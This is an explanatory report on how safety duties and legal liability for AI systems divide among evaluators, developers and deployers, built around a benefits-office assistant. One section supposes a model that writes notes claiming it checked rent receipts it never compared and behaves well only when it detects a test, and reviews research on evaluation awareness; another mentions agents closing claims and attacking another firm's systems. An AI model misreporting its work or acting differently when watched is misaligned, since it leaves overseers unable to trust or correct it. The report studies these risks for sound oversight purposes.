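### What an evaluator can owe

An evaluator can describe accurately what it tested, but it can't promise that a system is safe and usually can't stop its release. Suppose an evaluator runs the benefits office's assistant on 300 randomly chosen old cases and finds four wrong answers. An accurate report would give the error rate as 1.3%, add that the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 3.4%, and name the version, the rulebook and the month. If the vendor advertised only "98.7% accurate" on its website, the office couldn't judge whether the result still applied in December. Lin and colleagues recommend setting these conditions before anyone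 interprets the data, which also makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

The report should also state what the evaluator could not find out. If the vendor refused to supply cases with irregular income, the right verdict on those cases is "insufficient evidence", and a buyer should not read it as a pass. The report should also disclose any redactions, who paid for the evaluation, and how many versions the developer tried before choosing one to publish. Even evaluators who lack access can put some pressure on a company by saying publicly that it refused a request, which can embarrass it into agreeing next time. To do this, they must negotiate the right to speak before they start.

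Evaluators and developers owe safe testing mainly to people outside their contract. Before a test that could harm others, they need to agree on who will confirm that the test environment is closed, who will watch the test and who can stop it. If they leave this vague, each may assume that the other has checked. If a model does reach another organisation's system, the people running the test need to tell that organisation quickly enough to limit the damage.

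## What developers and deployers can each control and detect

An evaluator's report describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, the developer, the product company and the benefits office keep making decisions that change how the assistant behaves. Often one organisation makes such a decision and only another can see it go wrong.

### Decisions that shape behaviour after training

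The arrangement varies between products, but in the benefits office it might look like this:

| Decision | Who usually controls it | Who can see it fail | What can happen when these are different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Product company | Caseworkers with unusual claims | The model gets better at common cases and worse at rare ones, and the company never hears about it |
| Standing instructions | Product company | Caseworkers, who see the answers but not the instructions | Staff work around a fault that the company could fix by editing one sentence |
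| Data sources | Product company and the office's policy staff | People who know the current rules | The assistant keeps quoting an old income limit |
| Tools and permissions | Office managers, within what the product allows | Caseworkers and claimants | The assistant repeats a harmful action until somebody complains |
| Human approval | Office managers | The reviewers | Managers count approvals and assume that each one was a real check |
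| Logging | Developer and product company | Anyone investigating a complaint | The investigator needs a record that nobody kept |
| Monitoring | Developer across all customers; office for its own cases | Each sees only part of the problem | The office takes a fault for a one-off, and the developer doesn't recognise it as a fault |
| Updates | Developer | Caseworkers | Answers change and the office can't tell why |
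| Withdrawal | Developer for the model; office for its own use | Caseworkers and claimants | The office can stop using a harmful version but can't stop other offices from using it |

Permissions matter more as assistants become agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Reed and colleagues distinguish setting a goal, which only the human user does, from choosing the means, which the user leaves to the agent. If a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of incomplete claims, the agent may choose to close them unless its permissions prevent it.

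To explain a wrong answer, an investigator needs logs that record the conversation, the version of the model that ran, the instructions that came with the question and the documents the assistant retrieved. The product company can easily save this information, but nobody can reliably recover it a year later. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring can count against an organisation, because a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim it didn't know about a problem.

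Monitoring works best when the office and the developer share what they find. Suppose a fault affects one answer in 10,000. An office that asks 200 questions a day will see it about once every ten weeks and may dismiss it as a fluke. A developer whose system gives ten million answers a day will produce about 1,000 faulty ones daily, but its staff may not recognise them because they don't know the county's rules.

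An office that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has more control over when the model is updated or withdrawn, since the developer can't change or retire that copy. However, the office loses the developer's monitoring, and anyone with access to the weights can remove the safeguards around the model.

### A sound model with too much authority

Suppose the assistant checks renewal files for missing papers. Each month it marks 200 files as lacking proof of income, and none of the 200 contains pay slips. But the post room takes three days to scan paper documents, and in 10 of these cases the pay slips are waiting in a tray. At first, the assistant only drafts closure notices, and caseworkers who know about the delay check the tray and catch nine of the ten mistakes. Then a manager with a large backlog lets the assistant close claims without review, and the number of households that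 wrongly lose food assistance rises from one a month to ten.

The model hasn't changed, and its reports on the files are as accurate as before. The developer could not have found the problem in its tests because it didn't know about the post room. The office could have prevented the harm by keeping the review or by waiting a week before closing a claim. Within the office, the manager controlled the permission, but the caseworkers knew about the delay. The product company also had some control, since it chose to offer automatic closure and could have left it off by default.

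### What a test of the model can show about its use

Safety engineers in other fields expect failures of this kind. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models is typically "upstream", meaning it covers questions that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

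Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that tests of a model cannot by themselves support claims about how a deployed system will behave. They describe two medical systems that run on the same model. One relays the model's first answer to a question about a drug interaction. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone can't show which kind of advice a patient will get.

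Two trained coders, who did not write the paper, examined 16 benchmarks to find out what existing tests measure. They scored each benchmark on eight features that matter in use, giving 0 if it ignored the feature, 1 if it covered the feature partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured the feature explicitly. The counts below come from adding up their published scores.

| Feature | Benchmarks scoring 1 or 2 | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
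|---|---|---|
| Asking about unclear requests | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer how the system works | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Remembering earlier parts of a conversation | 7 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding with the user | 6 | 2 |
| Sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
| Working within realistic rules and oversight | 11 | 1 |

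The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. For a benefits office, the most worrying result is that no benchmark measured whether a system helps its user check an answer. A model would not score higher on these benchmarks for showing a caseworker the date of the rule it cites. Using prompts from real people did not solve the problem. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, but it scored above zero on one feature, while Chatbot Arena did so on four.

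Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether standing instructions could supply the missing help. They gave three models four different sets of instructions and 15 medical, legal and technical questions, which produced 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored the transcripts from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for helping the user check the answer, on the 12 questions that left out important details:

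| Standing instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

A company that built its product on Claude could get the highest possible score by adding the right instructions, but the same instructions did not improve GPT-4o's score. A deployer's control therefore depends partly on which model the developer supplies. Llama did best with no special instructions, which suggests that developers can also influence this behaviour through training.

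The experiment supports the paper's main claim but contradicts one of its proposed rules. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that evidence from a lower level, such as a model's answers to fixed questions, gives "only an upper bound" on how well a deployed system will do. Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with better instructions, so a deployed system can also do better than the model's basic score suggests.

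The experiment was small, with 12 transcripts behind each average, and the coders scored only three of the eight features. Claude's perfect score shows that it followed an instruction to write the kind of thing the coders were looking for, but no real users took part, so the score doesn't show that a reader would have caught more mistakes. The results for GPT-4o also fit poorly with an example in the paper, in which GPT-4o follows the checking instructions exactly. Vishwarupe and colleagues label the example illustrative, but a reader who saw only the example would expect the instructions to work on GPT-4o.

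Their list of features comes mostly from research on how people interact with computers. They accept that a list based on other research, such as work on models that exploit flaws in their reward, would have produced a different audit. They suggest that anyone who claims a model is aligned should state which instructions, users, task and oversight they tested it with, and write "not measured" where they have no evidence.

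### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, people can't meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any email like this would also refuse to write a lot of ordinary marketing.

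They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past requests, which together reveal more about a person's purpose than a single request does.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They also think it makes sense to study the model itself when the concern is that people will rely on its wrong answers. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

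The argument is strongest when a person has a harmful purpose that the model can't detect. It is much weaker when the model does something that neither its user nor its deployer wanted, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If training has taught a model to hide its mistakes or to behave better during tests, that tendency can appear in any office that uses the model. The office's settings may affect how much harm results, but they didn't create the tendency.

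A deployer may also be unable to detect it. Vishwarupe and colleagues show that one model can behave differently in two systems. Two different models can also give the same answer on every file an office has handled and still differ on the next one, so good results in one office can't establish what a model has learned.

### A model that misreports its own work

Suppose the office asks the assistant to compare the rent on each claim form with a rent receipt and to write a note confirming that the two match. The software loads both documents into the model, so the log looks the same whether or not the model compares them. In 2% of files, the model writes the note without making the comparison. The figures match in 95% of files, so most of these notes happen to reach the right conclusion.

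An office that handles 20,000 files a year would have 400 notes describing work that the model didn't do. About 20 of those would hide a real mismatch, or one wrong result in every 1,000 files. If staff recheck 300 random files by hand, they have a 74% chance of finding no errors (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). They would need to recheck about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it would look like an ordinary slip.

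An office that already suspected the problem could put false receipts into 300 test files. If the model skipped 2% of comparisons at random, the office would have a 99.8% chance of catching at least one skipped comparison. But if the model makes every comparison when a file looks like a test, the false receipts won't expose the problem. Asking the model won't settle the question either. As Reed and colleagues note, a language model will give a plausible explanation of its reasoning, but it need not be true.

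Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

Some models have become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from AISI, the British institute, for two versions of Claude. When AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only unprompted remarks would therefore have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

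The evidence that this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. The same paper describes earlier work in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also describes work on open-weight models in which similar changes had little or no effect on the models' answers. Researchers therefore take the behaviour in the benefits office example seriously as a possibility, but it is not a known fault of current products.

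Developers have better tools than deployers for investigating whether a model can tell it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often one developer's model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. A much higher rate during evaluations would suggest that the tests looked artificial. The report warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

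Developers can also make their tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applied three measures of evaluation awareness to GPT-5.2. All three rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use, and much closer to them than to the rates in conventional alignment tests. This comparison requires records of real use and, for one measure, access to the model's reasoning. A benefits office has only its own records and may not see the reasoning.

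The office does have the advantage of real files. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task that the model is being tested from clues in the test environment. If the tasks are the same in testing and in use, any suspicion they arouse should appear in both, so the test can still represent real use reasonably well. An office that runs old cases through its ordinary software may therefore give the model fewer clues than a laboratory would. But it still can't check enough files to find a fault this rare.

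A different organisation was best placed to correct each of the two failures in the benefits office. The office knew about its post room and could change the assistant's permissions. With the rent receipts, only the developer could retrain the model, and it also had the best chance of discovering the fault, though it might still have missed it. This illustrates Reed and colleagues' objection to placing the whole burden on one party, since a rule that always blamed the deployer, or always the developer, would be unfair in one of the two cases. The legal duties that follow from control are a separate question.

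### Whether a human reviewer has real control

A common response to either failure is to make a person approve each decision. This can work well when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, as the caseworkers did about the post room. It works much less well when the reviewer has to notice a rare mistake in a long series of correct-looking notes.

Automation bias, or relying on a system too readily, makes this harder. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On a monitoring task, these participants did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. Reviewing benefit claims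 is a very different task, but the temptation to trust a tool that is usually right is similar. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's recommendations may eventually rubber-stamp them.

Lack of time makes this worse. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 42 in a seven-hour day. If the assistant sends her 200 proposed closures that day, her name goes on all of them even though she can properly check only 21%.

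Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, argues that people in the reviewer's position can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. In the benefits office, investigators might find the reviewer's signature on a wrongly closed claim and look no further.

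Organisations have also tried to blame the software. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch tax authority system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, insisting that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

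According to Reed and colleagues, a reviewer has real control only if she has visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. In the benefits office, she would need to see the documents as well as the assistant's note, have enough time to read them, and be able to refuse a closure without missing her targets. The office can test this by carefully rechecking proposed closures. If 10 of every 200 are wrong but reviewers refuse only one, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. The office should then send them fewer cases or take away the assistant's power to propose closures, because a second reviewer would probably have the same problem.

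### Where safety specialists should work

In 2026, contributors to online AI safety forums argued over where safety specialists are most useful. Some wanted them inside every organisation that adopts AI. Others thought most should work at or near the laboratories that train the models.

Supporters of spreading expertise point to older industries. Airlines don't build aircraft, but they have their own safety staff. In 2011 guidance, American banking regulators told banks to check the financial models they use, including those bought from vendors, and to have informed people challenge them. Supporters also argue that organisations under pressure gradually give up precautions, as the manager did when she removed the review, so somebody on site has to notice this and have the authority to object.

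Those who favour doing alignment work in the laboratories argue that some of it is possible only there. Researchers who study how a model produces its answers need its weights and often its training records. Only the developer can see patterns across all its customers. For the most serious risks, such as help with making biological weapons, a single failure anywhere could be catastrophic, so checks in individual offices are not enough. Someone who wants specialists in ordinary organisations can accept this last point and still think most everyday failures need local attention.

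The two sides also disagree about where specialists should work if AI advances quickly. One side expects the decisive events to happen at a few companies, so it wants scarce specialists to go there. The other expects organisations in a hurry to hand tasks to AI faster than they learn to supervise it, which would make the need for specialists within those organisations more urgent.

Separating the developer's job from the benefits office's resolves part of the disagreement. The office needs someone who understands claims, can run the old test cases, read the logs and limit permissions, and has the authority to switch the assistant off. This person doesn't need to be a researcher who can interpret a model's internal workings. They would probably have prevented the wrongful closures but would have had little chance of finding the false notes about rent receipts. For faults of that kind, the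 office depends on specialists at the developer and on contract terms that require the developer to pass on what they find.

The comparison with airlines is also limited because airlines get detailed manuals and safety notices from the manufacturer, and a local AI specialist can't do the same job without something similar. Many benefits offices are too small to employ a specialist, but a state could hire a small team for all its counties. That team could spot a fault that looks like a fluke in each office but keeps appearing across the state.

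## How law and contracts divide liability

When a developer and a deployer could each have prevented a harm and neither did, the law must determine which of them pays. This also affects how careful they are beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. The law can hold a party liable without finding it at fault, mainly on the grounds that it can prevent the harm cheaply.

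### When two parties can prevent the same harm

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm to people outside the contract between its developer and its deployer. The developer can spend $20,000 on extra testing, which by itself cuts the chance to 4%. The deployer can spend $5,000 on checking the system's output, which by itself cuts the chance to 5%. If both do this, the chance falls to 2%. Expected harm is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size.

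| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Deployer only | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both companies take care. But each company looks at its own costs, so whether it takes care depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

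| Who pays for the harm | Does the developer take care? | Does the deployer take care? | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, so the victims bear it | No | No | $100,000 |
| Developer alone | Yes | No | $60,000 |
| Deployer alone | No | Yes | $55,000 |
| Half each | No | Yes | $55,000 |
| Developer 70%, deployer 30% | Yes | Yes | $45,000 |

If the developer pays for all the harm a system causes, it will test the system, but the deployer gains nothing by spending $5,000 on checks. If the deployer pays instead, the developer has no reason to test.

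Splitting the loss equally doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would skip testing. When the deployer checks the output, the developer's testing lowers expected harm from $50,000 to $20,000. Testing costs $20,000, but a developer that bears half the loss would save only $15,000. It needs to bear at least two-thirds of the loss for testing to be worthwhile. The deployer needs to bear at least a quarter, because its checks lower expected harm by $20,000 once the developer has tested. Both are careful only if the developer's share is between about 67% and 75%. No legislature could work out that range for every AI product, and the range would not exist if care cost slightly more.

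Negligence law doesn't require shares of liability to be set in advance, because a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would expect both precautions, the developer spends $20,000 to avoid an expected bill of $50,000, and the deployer spends $5,000 to avoid one of $40,000. But the victims then bear the remaining $20,000 of expected harm, since neither company was negligent.

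American courts sometimes compare costs in a similar way. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly had none, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards for managing AI risks may already carry some legal weight, since a court can consider whether a developer's practice was reasonable, not just whether it was common.

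Negligence law works less well when nobody could have foreseen the fault. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that people can't foresee many, perhaps most, AI errors unless they can understand how the system works. Courts also have to find out what each party did. They can ask a benefits office for its checking procedures, but a developer's decision to skip a test may leave no record.

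### Why contracts don't always repair the rule

In theory, the two companies can fix a bad liability rule by making a deal. If the developer alone is liable, the deployer's checks would save the developer $20,000 in expected payments. The developer could offer the deployer a $10,000 discount for doing them, and both would gain. If the deployer alone is liable, the developer's extra tests are worth $30,000 to the deployer, which could pay $25,000 for them. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that people who can bargain easily can reach the cheapest arrangement whichever of them the law holds liable.

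The deal depends on each side being able to check that the other kept its promise. A deployer that pays $25,000 for testing it can't verify may get a certificate but no tests. The developer has the same problem if the deployer's manager promises careful checks but her staff approve everything.

Bargaining power might only decide who gets more of the saving when the parties are evenly matched, but a small benefits office may find that the developer won't negotiate at all. Suppose the testing is one $2 million project that would be worth $30,000 to each of 100 customers. The total benefit would be $3 million, but no single customer would pay for the whole project. The developer could raise each customer's price by $25,000 and do the tests, but customers would have reason to accept the increase only if they could tell that the tests had been done.

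People outside the contract can't make such a deal. The claimant has nothing to offer the developer in return for better testing. If the law makes neither company pay for her loss, neither has a financial reason to bargain over preventing it.

### The European Union's division of duties

The EU AI Act divides duties by role and places most of them on the developer, which it calls the "provider". The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which the Act identifies largely by their purpose. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and give deployers instructions.

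Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system is creating a serious risk, the deployer must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. A benefits office, for example, would have to describe which claimants the system affects, how it could harm them, and what the office will do if that happens.

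Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a European office buys an assistant meant only for looking up rules, and a manager connects it to the case files so that it can decide claims. The office is now a provider and has to document a system it did not train. The original provider normally has to supply the information the office needs, but not if it clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The office may then have little help in meeting its new duties.

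These duties do not apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, delayed them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits and hiring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

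Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the division suits AI agents, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that each party's role is clear. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The experiment was informal and the losses were trivial, but instructions based on the system's record at Anthropic would not have prepared the Journal for how its staff would exploit the system.

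Breaking the Act can lead to fines but does not in itself entitle a victim to compensation. A separate directive would have made some negligence claims over AI easier to bring, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Product liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate people harmed by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

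Several of the directive's rules address difficulties that AI creates. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces after the sale. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability for it. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from either, and neither company can use a contract to escape its liability to the victim.

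However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A patient whose AI-controlled pump gave the wrong dose could claim under it. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, such as losing a month of food assistance because of an outdated income limit.

The directive puts strict liability mainly on manufacturers and importers, so an ordinary deployer will seldom face it. In the two-party example, the deployer would therefore take too little care. But the directive leaves national negligence and contract law in place, so a victim may still have a separate claim against a hospital that ignored the pump's alarms.

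A directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. If a state misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company until the state implements it. Products already on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules, which leave the status of software in dispute.

### Colorado's second attempt

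In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions, but repealed it before it took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the legislature dropped the requirements that developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and that deployers run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year.

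The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and public benefits when a system's output is a non-trivial factor and affects the outcome.

| When | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Describes intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and types of training data; explains how to monitor and review the system | Tells people that it uses the system |
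| After a material update | Notifies deployers within a reasonable time | Has no specific duty |
| After a decision that harms someone | Has already supplied the information that the deployer needs for its explanation | Explains the system's role within 30 days; on request, explains how to correct data and offers human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Keeps them for three years | Keeps them for three years after the decision |

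The law would not cover an assistant that only summarises rules for a caseworker, but it would probably cover one that marks files for closure. It is less clear whether the benefits office itself has to comply, because the law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a public body.

The human reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the original evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. These requirements address much of the problem of reviewers who approve whatever they see, but they still depend on employers giving reviewers enough time. A company that refuses a review as too costly must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

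Information about the system flows mainly from developer to deployer. NTIA recommended that deployers also tell developers how their systems perform in use, so that developers can adjust them. Colorado's law does not require this, so a deployer that discovers a fault could say nothing and leave the developer's other customers to find it themselves.

#### Who pays for discrimination

Under the law, a court also divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when a lawsuit alleges discrimination under the state's existing laws. A developer is liable only if the deployer used its system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* concludes that developers need to describe their systems' intended uses clearly.

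Any one item on that list is enough, which limits what a developer can gain by describing the system's uses narrowly. If the manual rules out hiring decisions but the sales staff promote the system for hiring, the developer has still marketed it for that use.

Dividing fault can also leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the deployer 60% at fault and the developer 40%. If the deployer is bankrupt, the victim may collect only $40,000, because the act does not itself let her recover the whole sum from either party, though other laws might. The EU's product liability rules would place the risk of the deployer's bankruptcy on the developer.

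Colorado voids contract terms that would shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other party. It makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. It still allows insurance. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) predicts that the fault rules will make documentation and contracts central to compliance, because each side will want evidence of what the other knew.

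None of this helps a claimant when an error harms everyone equally. The outdated income limit may have nothing to do with discrimination, and the law creates no new right to sue over it. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, he usually has to give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before he takes action.

#### Whether Colorado can enforce it

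The duties start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), the department objected, among other things, that the law compelled speech and imposed obligations that took account of race and sex. xAI and Colorado agreed to a court order that also covers the replacement law.

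Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November. Under the order, xAI has 28 days after final adoption to ask for an injunction. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI might not file, and says the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the motion. Jones Walker reads the order as also protecting companies from later enforcement over violations during the wait. If that is right, the state may never penalize a company for ignoring the law in January. Discrimination lawsuits can go ahead in the meantime.

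The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law could override even the narrower version of Colorado's AI law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

### Three court cases

#### A vendor sued over its customers' hiring

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued the vendor instead of the employers. Workday replied that it only supplies tools and that its customers decide whom to hire.

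In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of Mobley's discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to the software a job people traditionally do, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished the software from a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which plays no part in the decision.

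In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But if the agency theory succeeds, a vendor can be directly liable for decisions its customers delegate to its software, even without an AI law like Colorado's.

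Employers remain responsible when they hire a vendor. The October draft of Colorado's rules took the same approach to staffing firms. An employer that hired from a firm's AI-generated shortlist would remain responsible for compliance, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

#### An airline bound by its chatbot

Canada's best-known case concerns a deployer, Air Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

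In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page.

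The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. The chatbot's developer was not a party, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from its supplier. The ruling most helps a customer who relied on a wrong answer and can prove what it cost them. A benefits claimant has a harder case if only the caseworker saw the assistant's answer.

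A California statute in effect since January 2026 bars a version of the airline's argument. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that someone else was also at fault.

#### A developer that blames misuse

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a developer that supplied its system directly to a user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o defectively, failed to warn users of its dangers and acted negligently.

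In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited use for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family argues that the dangerous replies resulted from how OpenAI designed the product.

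These are the parties' arguments, not a court's findings. California law generally allows misuse to defeat a product liability claim completely only when the misuse was too extraordinary for the manufacturer to foresee. OpenAI's terms make that defense harder, because a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it. The terms and the referrals to help could still support a narrower argument that OpenAI took reasonable precautions. How well those measures worked would then matter more than whether the user had agreed to the terms.

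### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the developer in the two-party example would otherwise pay for all the harm, but its liability is capped at $50,000. If the deployer is already taking care, testing would lower the developer's expected payment from $2,500 to $1,000. Testing costs $20,000, so the developer would not do it to save $1,500. The cap would have to be at least about $667,000 for testing to save the developer as much as it costs.

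Liability caps appear to be very common in AI vendors' contracts. According to figures from the contract analysis company TermScout, published by Stanford Law School's CodeX centre in 2025, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, while only 38% cap the customer's. Large customers may negotiate better terms. A cap doesn't normally bind a victim who never agreed to it, but it can prevent a customer that has compensated the victim from recovering the money from the vendor.

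An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If a deployer fully indemnifies a liable developer, the effect is the same as holding only the deployer liable, and the developer loses its reason to test. Developers can also indemnify their customers. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all promised to protect business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output, but those promises don't cover a wrong answer about someone's income.

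Kim and Kesari's counts of state contract terms don't show how often indemnities protect the buyer, because they group indemnities with other boilerplate, whichever side a clause protects. Even a favourable indemnity is worth only what the other party can pay. If a product company with $200,000 in assets promises to cover a $1,000,000 loss, the buyer may have to pay the other $800,000.

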